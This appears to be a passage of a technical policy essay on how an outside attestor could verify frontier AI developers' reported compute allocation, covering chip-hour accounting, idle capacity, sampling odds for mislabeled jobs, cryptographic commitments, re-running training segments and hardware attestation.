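A proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei is a useful test of the argument because it doesn't mention compute. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled such waits using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait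 delayed it by 37 days. The effect was modest because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

To verify the wait, an auditor would need to know which model each internal job ran, when the job ran and whether it was for AI research. The auditor would also need some assurance that the new model wasn't running on other chips. The first step of VCAD would supply most of this. The published percentages would hardly help, because a team could break the rule with 1 percent of the developer's compute. Lifland's argument is convincing about the need for complete, detailed records, but weaker about the need for a regular split into categories.

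His group doesn't insist on the cap either. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) replies to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. The post rates the cap as about as good as blocking internal use, or slightly better, and recommends combining the two if that is politically feasible. The cap would slow research immediately, while a limit on internal use would have more effect later.

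### What a correct percentage can hide

The most serious objection to reporting shares is that a developer could report them truthfully and still do what its rivals fear. Leicht notes that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". A developer may not have to game them, since one with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could put 15 percent of its compute into a single 90-day training run and reach about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without breaking the cap.

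Growth in total compute makes this worse. Cutting capabilities work from 66 to 15 percent of compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4 if the total stays the same. If the total doubles every year, capabilities researchers will have as much compute as before the cut after a little over two years, and every report in between will correctly show 15 percent. The example disclosure gives only percentages, so readers couldn't detect this growth. Publishing the total in H100-equivalents as well would let them see it, although some developers would regard the total as a trade secret.

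The AI Futures Project has itself pointed out another weakness of fixed shares, which is that they add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak and slowing down is less valuable. The same percentage adds less time later, when AI systems could help with safety research and moving too fast is more dangerous.

Undeclared data centers are a problem for any report of this kind. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for rival countries to check each other's compute, calls the problem very important but leaves it out of scope because the solutions seem more political than technical.

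The reports can still be useful, but a rival should ask for the total compute, the largest training runs and the list of facilities as well as a percentage. These would help to show whether a low share reflects real restraint.

### Minimum shares and published research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had proposed a different rule three months earlier, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The rule would set minimum shares of compute for approved uses instead of a maximum for capabilities R&D. Developers would have to use perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.

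With the requirement to publish, an auditor would mainly have to check that the developer had published its work, which is far easier than telling safety research from capabilities research. By default, the developer would have to release the results and code of all work done with the safety share of its compute. It could still use that compute to improve its models, but it would pay for all of the work and its competitors could use the results.

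Safety researchers often need to experiment on a developer's best models and code, but the developer won't let them if it has to publish everything afterwards. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for more exemptions. It would also start with a safety share of only about 5 percent, and raise it if the work seemed to be improving safety without adding much to capabilities.

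For the customer share, the auditors would work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee. Developers would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The November plan drops this blanket promise and instead asks developers to report how much customer traffic they train on. That is probably more realistic, but someone then has to trace the traffic after it leaves the serving system.

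The two plans also differ in how strict they are. With minimums of 70 and 25 percent, only 5 percent of compute is left for capabilities R&D. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute, for an effective total of 10 percent. At the initial safety share of 5 percent, however, up to 25 percent would be left, more than the later 15 percent cap allows.

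The minimums of 70 and 25 percent add up to 95 percent, but the developer in the November example leaves 7 percent of its compute idle, so it couldn't comply even if it gave up capabilities R&D entirely. The minimums would have to apply only to compute in use, and the auditor would have to check that chips reported as idle really were idle. Under a cap, a developer can comply with any amount of idle compute, but it has a reason to exaggerate the amount, because a larger total makes the capabilities share look smaller.

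Economic modeling gives some reason to care about the safety share itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. If running at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the chance under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody knows. But if the model is even roughly right, a report that showed only a falling capabilities share would omit important information, and an auditor would have to vouch for the safety share as well.

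In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also proposed moving compute and staff towards inference and new applications, but only after automated AI research passes a danger threshold. An auditor would still have to start work before then, because nobody could tell how much compute had moved without a record of how the developer used it before the threshold.

### Anthropic's cost split

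The closest thing to such a report from a frontier developer is probably a figure in the accounts in Anthropic's S-1, the document that a US company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the filing splits a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the money went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. These proportions are compatible with Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example.

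An S-1 has to include audited annual accounts, but a company may add half-year figures that no auditor has examined. Even with a clean audit opinion, a split of costs would not measure the split of chip use, because chips have different prices. Anthropic, for example, has contracts for both GPUs and Google's TPUs. Suppose that the hypothetical developer pays $4 an hour for each training chip and $2 for each serving chip. Serving customers then accounts for 22 percent of its costs but 36 percent of its chip-hours. If the prices were reversed, serving would account for 53 percent of costs, even though the chips had done the same work.

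The R&D category is also too broad for a rival's purposes. It can include safety research and evaluations as well as the training of a more capable model, so a developer could halve its capabilities work, double its safety research and report a similar R&D bill. Six months is too long a period as well, because a six-week pause could easily go unnoticed in the total, especially if the developer kept paying for the chips it had reserved.

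Financial accounts can reveal compute that a scheduler log omits, because they record what the company pays for. If a subsidiary rents 8,000 chips abroad, the log at headquarters may not include them, but the rent should appear in the group's accounts. An attestor could compare the total bill with the list of facilities and ask about any payment that didn't match. Executives are also less likely to invent the figures in accounts, because they face legal penalties for misleading investors.

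But financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and much smaller ones would matter to a rival. One percent of Anthropic's half-year bill is $89 million. At $4 per chip-hour, this would pay for about 22 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

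## Whether the records account for every chip-hour

A list of payments can reveal chips that a developer left out, but an attestor also has to establish what happened to all the chips' time. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, which means measuring how much compute a developer had and checking that the declared uses add up to nearly all of it. (In Heim and colleagues' earlier usage, the term meant only estimating how much a cloud customer had consumed.) For the facilities on the developer's list, the sum is:

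chips × hours = logged use + idle time + unexplained remainder

Records are never perfect, so they will rarely account for every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the developer must instead show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Idle hours count as unverified until somebody produces evidence that the chips were idle.

Over 14 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s has 100,000 × 336 hours = 33.6 million chip-hours. If the scheduler logged 31,248,000 of them and the developer reports the other 2,352,000 as idle, the idle share is 7 percent, the same as in Larsen and Dean's example disclosure.

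The remainder here is zero, but it would always be zero if the developer calculated idle time by subtracting logged use from the total. The idle figure would then include any secret job missing from the log, so the attestor has to measure idle time separately. If power meters on the servers showed only 2 million idle chip-hours, 352,000 of the chip-hours reported as idle would be unexplained.

### Testing each term

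| Term | Developer's record | Evidence to compare it with | A likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Equipment list | Purchase and lease records, suppliers' delivery records, cloud invoices, a physical count | A cluster is missing from the list |
| Hours | Dates when each chip entered and left service | Invoices, power readings | The developer counts chips once and assumes the number never changed |
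| Logged use | Scheduler log | Power readings for each server | Someone ran a job without the scheduler, or the log counts a shared chip twice |
| Idle time | Repair tickets, list of spare chips | Power readings, visits to switched-off racks | The developer calculated it by subtraction |

An attestor should check the number of chips most carefully, because the chip-hours still add up if a developer leaves a whole building out of both its equipment list and its log. The attestor should therefore start from evidence outside the developer's own records. It can pick deliveries from a supplier's records, or servers on the data center floor, and look for them on the developer's list. Starting from the list and looking for those chips on the floor would only prove that the listed chips exist, which a rival probably doesn't doubt.

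With eight chips to a server, the cluster has 12,500 servers. If 1 percent of the servers on the floor were missing from the list, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a count only covers the day it happens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors also install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave the building between visits.

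Clusters can also grow during the period. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 chips arrived halfway through the 14 days. If the developer multiplied its chip count on the last day by 336 hours, it would overstate the total by 1.68 million chip-hours, and it would probably have to report the excess as idle. If it used the count from the first day, it would understate the total by the same amount. The attestor therefore needs the date each batch entered service. Cloud invoices often cover a calendar month, so the attestor would also need the daily figures behind them.

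Logged use can be lower than actual use because an administrator may be able to sign in to a server and start a program without going through the scheduler. To catch this, the attestor needs a record that the scheduler doesn't produce. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. The meters only have to show whether a chip was working, not what it was calculating.

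One meter for the whole building would not be enough to detect secret work on idle chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates developers' compute, puts server power at about 1,275 watts per H100. At that rate the cluster's servers can draw about 128 megawatts, and the 7,000 chips that are idle on average would add about 9 megawatts if they were secretly working. Ordinary changes in the other chips' workload could easily be that large. A secret job would be much more obvious on a single server's meter, because a server that was supposedly idle all week would be drawing up to 10 kilowatts.

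### Rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This helps an attestor because the cloud company that owns the hardware holds a second set of records, which the developer can hardly alter. The attestor should ask the cloud company for its records rather than accept the developer's copies, and should ask about every account held by any company in the developer's group.

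*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, describes how a regulator could use such records. The regulator would apply the usual FLOP formula to all the hours the developer rented, with an assumed average utilization. The result is only an upper bound on the size of a training run, since the developer may have used the chips for other things. That suits an attestor who is testing completeness, provided that the assumed utilization is high enough.

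Erben and colleagues also warn that a cloud company's records are less valuable if the cloud company and the developer are closely tied or part of the same company. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab receive chips from their parent companies, which also use chips for other businesses such as advertising. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is wide, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. An attestor at DeepMind would have to examine that division, and probably much of Google's fleet, to make sure the lab hadn't borrowed chips from another department.

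Anthropic rents computing power from separate companies, but some of them have a stake in its success because they also finance it and distribute its models, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They criticize Anthropic's share-sale filing for not disclosing how much it pays each cloud company, and in early November they noted that it had not yet filed the contracts. Without the payment figures and contracts, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's bills match the chips it uses. An attestor could ask for these records as a condition of taking the job.

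### Several suppliers and types of chip

A developer that rents from four companies has four sets of invoices, and each company can see only the compute it supplies. Erben and colleagues note that a developer could exploit this by splitting a training run among suppliers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers that split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation, and are fairly optimistic that cloud companies' information can be used to catch them. An attestor with every supplier's records would see more than any one supplier, but would first have to make the records comparable.

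Chips that a cloud company uses to run a developer's models for the cloud company's own customers are hard to classify. Epoch AI estimates that this work took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and that Microsoft's chips running OpenAI's models may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. The developer may be unable to move these chips to research, which is a good reason to leave them out. But Anthropic pays for the chips that serve its models this way, so they would probably appear in its bills but not in its scheduler log. An attestor who didn't know about the arrangement would find a large number of billed chip-hours missing from the log, for an innocent reason. An attestor who did know should still check whether the contract lets the developer use the chips for something else.

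Epoch AI's estimates indicate how closely such records agree when an outsider has only totals. From OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is 506,000, about a third higher than the power estimate of 384,000. Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. It reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet an OpenAI memo put its capacity at the end of that year at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips or counted its costs differently. An attestor could check each of these explanations against dated invoices.

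An attestor needs to know the type of chip to estimate computing capacity from power data. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, one of Nvidia's GB200s equals about 2.5 H100s and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips about two-thirds of an H100. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s, and those GB200s have the rated capacity of 1,210 H100s. An attestor who had the power bill but not the equipment list could therefore misjudge a cluster's capacity by a factor of nearly two.

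Even with the list, a conversion based on peak speed is debatable. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that an operation on one chip design can represent more work than an operation on another. The attestor can avoid much of this problem by balancing the account separately for each type of chip, in chip-hours, and converting only at the end. Separate accounts would also reveal errors that cancel out in a converted total, such as 1,000 GB200s missing from the log while the use of Trainium2s is overstated by about 3,850 chips.

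### What the idle time could be used for

The example cluster reported 2,352,000 idle chip-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, the idle time would be enough for:

2,352,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over a year, the same idle share would amount to 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the 6.6 × 10²⁵ Rahman estimates for GPT-5 and close to the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. If the run could use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak throughput, it would pass the threshold at the same utilization.

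Each of the year's 26 reports would show 7 percent idle, so none would look unusual. An attestor should therefore keep a running total of unverified hours across reports and compare it with the size of run that the developer has promised not to exceed. At the speed assumed here, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 70 million chip-hours, or 8 percent of this cluster's year.

For the largest developers the margin is far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With that many chips, 70 million chip-hours is less than half a percent of a year's total, and an idle share of 7 percent would be enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 15 runs at the SB 53 threshold. A low idle percentage is therefore weak evidence at this scale, and the attestor needs evidence that the idle chips could not have worked together.

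How useful idle time is to a secret job depends largely on how it is spread. If the same 7,000 chips stand idle for the whole 14 days, they are a ready-made cluster. If every chip is idle for a total of 23.5 hours, split into short gaps, a secret job would have to load its data, resume, save its progress and free the chips before the next legitimate job arrived. With gaps of 30 minutes, ten minutes of loading and five of saving would waste half the time. Broken chips and unconnected new racks can't contribute. Spare chips are more worrying because they are in working order, connected to the network and idle by design.

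Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results. Rahman simulated training runs on small groups of chips that communicate over ordinary internet connections. The runs lost about 20 percent of their efficiency with two groups and about 85 percent in the worst case, with several hundred groups. Idle chips in one data center would have much faster connections and should lose less to communication, although Rahman's groups, unlike idle chips, were always available. With an 85 percent loss, the year's idle time would produce a model about as good as one from a conventional run of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips would still have performed 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run would break a FLOP limit for little gain. But communication losses may not remain a deterrent, since Rahman also cites a newer training method that tolerates hardware failures and mixtures of chip types.

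The simplest remedy is to switch off chips that nobody needs, because a chip without power can't train anything and a meter can confirm that it is off. Spares may have to stay on, but the attestor could send them a demanding calculation at random times and measure how long the answer takes, since a chip that was already busy would probably be late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses limiting the data that can flow between small groups of chips, which would make it hard for them to train one model together. A developer could apply such a limit to its spares and lift it when a spare replaced a failed chip. If measures like these covered five of the seven percentage points, the other two would still allow about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, which is well under the SB 53 threshold but over the limit of 10²⁵ in the sample opinion.

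### Why utilization figures are not enough

A developer can't prove that it had no capacity left for a secret run by showing that its chips were busy, because a secret run would itself make them busy. Low utilization isn't proof of spare capacity either. Baker and colleagues put the normal range at below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and say that there is no simple way to work out a chip's speed from outside measurements.

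One method starts from the declared work. The attestor verifies how many operations the declared jobs required and calculates how many chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed for them. This guards against a developer that finishes its declared jobs faster than it admits and uses the time saved for something else.

The answer depends heavily on what utilization the attestor treats as efficient. Suppose all the logged jobs in the 14-day example were training and ran at 40 percent utilization. If the attestor assumed 50 percent, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training, the declared work would account for only 25 million of the 31.2 million logged chip-hours. More than 6 million would seem to be missing, over twice the reported idle time, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues recognize the risk of false alarms and suggest assuming a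 utilization that operators achieve in practice, and even helping the developer reach it.

The count of operations is also uncertain. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard ways of estimating a training run's FLOP, from the hardware used and from the size of the model and its data, can differ by up to a factor of two. The attestor would do better to keep the main account in chip-hours and use estimates of operations as a second check on the largest jobs. Even if the account balances, separate tests are needed to check whether those jobs match their descriptions in the log.

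### Facilities outside the list

The account covers only the facilities that the developer declared, even if it balances. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could look for others with satellite images and energy data, but an attestor working under contract can do little more than follow up suspicious payments. Better hardware would not remove this limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof processors that could one day prove that nobody had trained a model above some size on a particular set of devices, but that proof would not cover any other devices. The opinion should state the limit next to its conclusion: "Our opinion covers only the chips and facilities in Schedule A. We compared that list with the Developer's payments and its suppliers' records. We did not search for other facilities, and we give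 no opinion on whether the Developer, its affiliates or anyone acting for them used any."

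## Whether the log entries describe what actually ran

A training job logged as a "serving test" uses the same number of chip-hours as it would if labeled correctly, so comparing the totals with invoices won't reveal the false label. The attestor needs other evidence linking the entry to the computation that ran.

The hypothetical job on 4,096 chips left a log entry, a launch script, a version of the code, a list of data files and 480 hourly checkpoints. A developer that wanted to falsify the job's history would have to make all of these records agree. The attestor can make this harder by preventing the developer from revising the records later, and by examining jobs that the developer couldn't have predicted it would choose.

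### Committing to records in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. A developer can therefore send the attestor the hash of a record on the day it creates the record, but keep the record itself. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Months later, the attestor can ask for the record, hash it and compare the two strings. The strings won't match if an administrator has since changed the job's category or a line of its script.

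Instead of sending a separate hash for every record, the developer can hash the records in pairs, then hash pairs of those hashes, and so on until only one hash remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, one 32-byte hash commits the developer to a million records. To show later that a particular record was among them, the developer only has to supply 20 other hashes.

For the hypothetical job, the developer would commit to the script, code version, data list and declared category at the start, to each checkpoint as the job saved it, and to the results at the end. Committing to the category early is especially important because the developer could otherwise wait to see which jobs the attestor picked and correct only those jobs' labels.

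A hash conceals a record only if outsiders can't guess the record's contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for a language model's answers, which consist of tokens (words or fragments of words). A typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so anyone could identify a one-token message by hashing every token and comparing the results. The paper suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message. Log entries are also easy to guess, since a job has only a few possible categories. The developer should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the number if the attestor asks for the entry.

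A commitment shows only that the developer hasn't changed its log entries since making it. The entries could have been false from the start, or could have left out a job. But the developer has to commit to them before knowing what the attestor will ask, and has to keep the files, because failing to produce one counts as failing the check. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that attestors can re-examine old records with newer software, so a cheating developer would have to anticipate what future reviewers might notice.

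### Drawing the sample

The attestor draws the sample after the developer has committed to its records. If the two sides don't trust each other to choose at random, they can use a method that Cankaya and colleagues propose for another part of their design. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to get the random number that selects the jobs. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to fix its number before seeing the other's.

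In Larsen and Dean's sample of about 30 projects, a project's chance of selection is proportional to its compute. If a share *p* of the sampled compute is mislabeled, each draw has a probability of 1 − *p* of missing it. The chance that *n* draws include at least one mislabeled project is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 30 draws, the chance of finding mislabeled compute at least once is about 26 percent if 1 percent of the compute is mislabeled, 79 percent if 5 percent is, and 96 percent if 10 percent is. The draws are independent, so a large project can come up more than once. The chance doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so 30 draws are as informative at a developer with a million chips as at one with a thousand. Finding smaller shares takes many more draws. According to Cankaya's draft, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error takes about 3,000 draws if 0.1 percent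 of the records are false.

The chance of sampling a mislabeled project depends heavily on which projects are in the pool. In Larsen and Dean's example of a developer that has slowed down, customer service uses 51 percent of all compute, other R&D uses 11 percent, and all work outside capabilities uses 73 percent. Suppose the developer has mislabeled a capabilities project that uses 1 percent of all compute as other R&D. Thirty draws from all work outside capabilities would have a 34 percent chance of including that project, because about 21 of them would land on customer service. The chance would rise to 94 percent if all thirty draws came from other R&D. An attestor should therefore probably sample R&D separately.

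Repeated reports also make mislabeling easier to detect. If 1 percent of the sampled compute were mislabeled in each of a year's 26 reports, the 780 draws, 30 from each report, would almost certainly include some of it. A project that lasted only two weeks would be subject to only 30 draws.

### When reviewers miss a false label

Drawing a mislabeled project isn't enough, because the reviewers still have to recognize it. If they do so with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. For 30 draws:

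| How often reviewers recognize a false label | 1% mislabeled | 5% mislabeled | 10% mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| Half the time | 14% | 53% | 79% |
| One time in five | 6% | 26% | 45% |

Even these odds may be optimistic, because they assume that the reviewers' chance of catching one mislabeled project is independent of whether they catch the others. A team that describes one capabilities project convincingly as safety research can probably describe the next one the same way. If there is a 50 percent chance that the team's description fools the reviewers every time, and a 50 percent chance that it never does, the chance of catching the team with 10 percent of projects mislabeled is 48 percent, not 79 percent. Drawing 3,000 projects would raise this only to 50 percent. The attestor would do better to examine fewer projects more thoroughly. It could also test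 its reviewers by having a few trusted employees plant mislabeled projects for them to find.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. If they wrongly doubt 5 percent of honest projects, they will raise one or two false alarms in each report and about 39 in a year, and readers might soon learn to ignore the alarms. A reviewer's doubt should therefore lead to a closer examination before anyone makes an accusation.

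### Code, outputs and interviews

After checking a project's hashes, a reviewer can read the launch script and code to see what program ran and on what data. A real serving test doesn't need to read a training dataset or save altered weights, so a training job logged as one should be easy to spot. But the reviewer often can't tell a job's purpose from its code. A program that scores 40 versions of a model on a set of questions could be part of a safety evaluation or a search for the best training method.

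The outputs are often more informative, because the reviewer can check what the developer did with them. If the next job continued training the version with the highest score, the evaluation was probably capabilities work. The links between jobs in Larsen and Dean's database would make this much easier to trace.

The attestor should also interview the job's owner without a manager present. Useful questions include what the owner wanted to learn, who asked for the work and who received the results. The attestor can then compare the answers with a colleague's account and with messages from the time. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, since people forget and employees have reasons to protect their employer. But a false label is harder to maintain when several people have to give the same false account. If an AI agent started the job, there may be no person who can explain it, and the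 attestor would have to read the agent's transcript instead.

AI reviewers could read every project rather than a sample. Cankaya's draft describes a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Restricting the answers limits how much confidential information can leak. But text in the files could mislead the AI, so people should check some of its verdicts, including some favorable ones.

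### Re-running part of a job

Documents can look genuine and agree with each other without describing what the chips computed. The most direct test is to redo some of the work. For the job on 4,096 chips, the attestor would pick one of the 480 hours at random and load the checkpoint from its start. It would then run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the checkpoint from the end of the hour. The developer has already committed to both checkpoints, so it can't replace them. Cankaya would also withhold the developer's result from the machine doing the re-run, so that a compromised machine couldn't copy it.

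Repeating one hour of the job takes 4,096 chip-hours. Re-running 30 hours would use 122,880 chip-hours, about 6 percent of the original job, and cost roughly $490,000 at $4 per chip-hour. If a tenth of the hours had false log entries, the chance of picking at least one of them would again be 96 percent. If the developer saved checkpoints every five minutes, 30 five-minute re-runs would use only about half a percent of the job's chip-hours, but the developer would have 12 times as many checkpoints to store.

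*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the auditor repeat the training. Both sides store their weights in Merkle trees. If their results differ, they compare the weights from halfway through the run to see which half contains the first difference, then keep halving that part. With 480 hourly checkpoints, they would need about nine comparisons to find the hour where the results diverged. A third party could then settle this much smaller dispute with little compute. But repeating an entire frontier run would double its cost, so a random sample is more realistic.

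A match is strong evidence that the declared code and data produced those weights. The attestor still wouldn't know what the developer wanted the model for, and would need other evidence that the chips did nothing else during that hour.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. AI chips split large sums into many parts, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the model of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

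In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that these differences between runs are much less random than they seem. When the chip model, software and batch size stayed the same, repeated runs usually matched to the last bit, even on A100s rented from two companies. Switching between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. The only real randomness in the tests came from software used for some compressed models. That software lets parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

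*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured similar differences in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Changing the batch changed these numbers by about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.0001 in 16-bit arithmetic and up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format.

An attestor who can't get an exact match has to set a tolerance. One way is to run the same honest job under all the conditions the rules allow, record how much the results vary, and accept anything within that range or slightly outside it. *Signed but Steerable* tried several tolerances and reported the smallest that accepted every honest result. The attestor should also run deliberately wrong jobs to check that the tolerance isn't wide enough to let false claims pass. The 8-bit format would need a tolerance about 300,000 times as wide as the 32-bit format would.

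Differences also build up during training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Re-running a short segment from the developer's own checkpoint limits this buildup.

### Recording enough for an exact match

Cankaya prefers to avoid tolerances by having developers record everything that affects the rounding. For inference, this means the chip model, the exact weights, how the developer split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the system is running, and logging it takes one number per step. Using such information, Cankaya's software ran the main building blocks of a model with 4 billion weights on ordinary processors and matched the results from four types of Nvidia chip bit for bit.

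Requiring a re-run to match the original exactly would make small discrepancies useful as evidence. If a developer reported the wrong batch size or software, the re-run would often show different rounding errors. An attestor who allowed a tolerance would probably dismiss those differences as noise.

The amount of hardware needed to check inference looks manageable. Checking 3,200 requests a day gives a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1 percent of its requests. For a model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each token, Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate a chip's rounding. Checking ten times as many requests, each much longer, would take about 275 processors, or at least 2,750 if they also had to imitate the rounding.

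But these experiments didn't cover training, which uses additional operations whose order can vary from run to run. Developers can choose versions of these operations that run in a fixed order, and Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. Even so, no outsider appears to have exactly reproduced part of a frontier training run.

Faulty hardware will also cause some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's training records to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the hypothetical 20-day job would have about 39 failures. A developer could falsely blame a mismatch on a fault to hide cheating, or be wrongly accused of cheating when a fault was real, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how to handle mismatches. They might repeat the segment on other chips first, then check the repair records, and inspect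 the whole job only if neither explains the difference.

### Training transcripts

All these checks depend heavily on files from the developer's own systems. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this dependence, and more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a workshop in May (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). The technical tools for verifying an international agreement aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert. A first attestation would therefore probably have to rely on commitments, samples, interviews and perhaps some re-runs.

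Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an influential early design. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory to a log that its owner couldn't alter. Inspectors would collect a random sample of chips and read their logs. For each hash, the developer would have to supply a training transcript, which is a record of the data, settings and saved weights that led to it. The inspectors would then re-run parts of the transcript.

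If the re-run matched, the inspectors would know how the developer had produced those weights. A hash that no transcript could reproduce would be evidence of an undeclared run. Researchers have since tested the re-running step on small models, but Shavit's full system of secure logs and inspections remains a proposal.

Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If each of the hypothetical job's 480 checkpoints took two terabytes, keeping them all would take nearly a petabyte. At the early 2026 price that Cankaya and colleagues use, the hard drives would cost about €17,000, not counting servers and backups. By comparison, the job's chip time would cost nearly $8 million at $4 per chip-hour.

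### Records signed by hardware

Remote attestation could make the log harder to falsify. A security module in the chip or server holds a secret key that the owner shouldn't be able to read. The module hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with the key.

A valid signature is evidence that a genuine module measured a particular program. It doesn't show what the program was used for, since the same training program could produce a misuse classifier or a frontier model. The signed record should therefore also include hashes of the data and settings, though someone would still have to inspect the data and settings themselves to judge the purpose.

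Nvidia already sells data center chips that support remote attestation, and companies are building tools for keeping cryptographic records of AI work. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a speaker demonstrates one such tool on a medical imaging model. The tool produced evidence of how the developers had built and tested the model, without revealing the model or the data or requiring anyone to repeat the work. The speaker puts the compute overhead at 10 percent, which would be a lot for a frontier developer. For the hypothetical job, that would be about 197,000 chip-hours, more than re-running 30 of its hours would take.

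A rival will believe the signature only if it trusts the manufacturer. Two American companies that buy the same chips may trust it, but rival governments probably won't. Cankaya's draft cites research showing that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout. It also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Nobody has shown that a secure module in a complex AI chip could withstand a government that controlled its manufacture.

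### Network taps and isolated re-runs

Cankaya's draft tries to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. It would record what enters and leaves a group of servers, then re-run some of the work nearby:

1. The attestor installs network taps on every cable that connects the servers to the outside. The taps hash the traffic and send out only the hashes.
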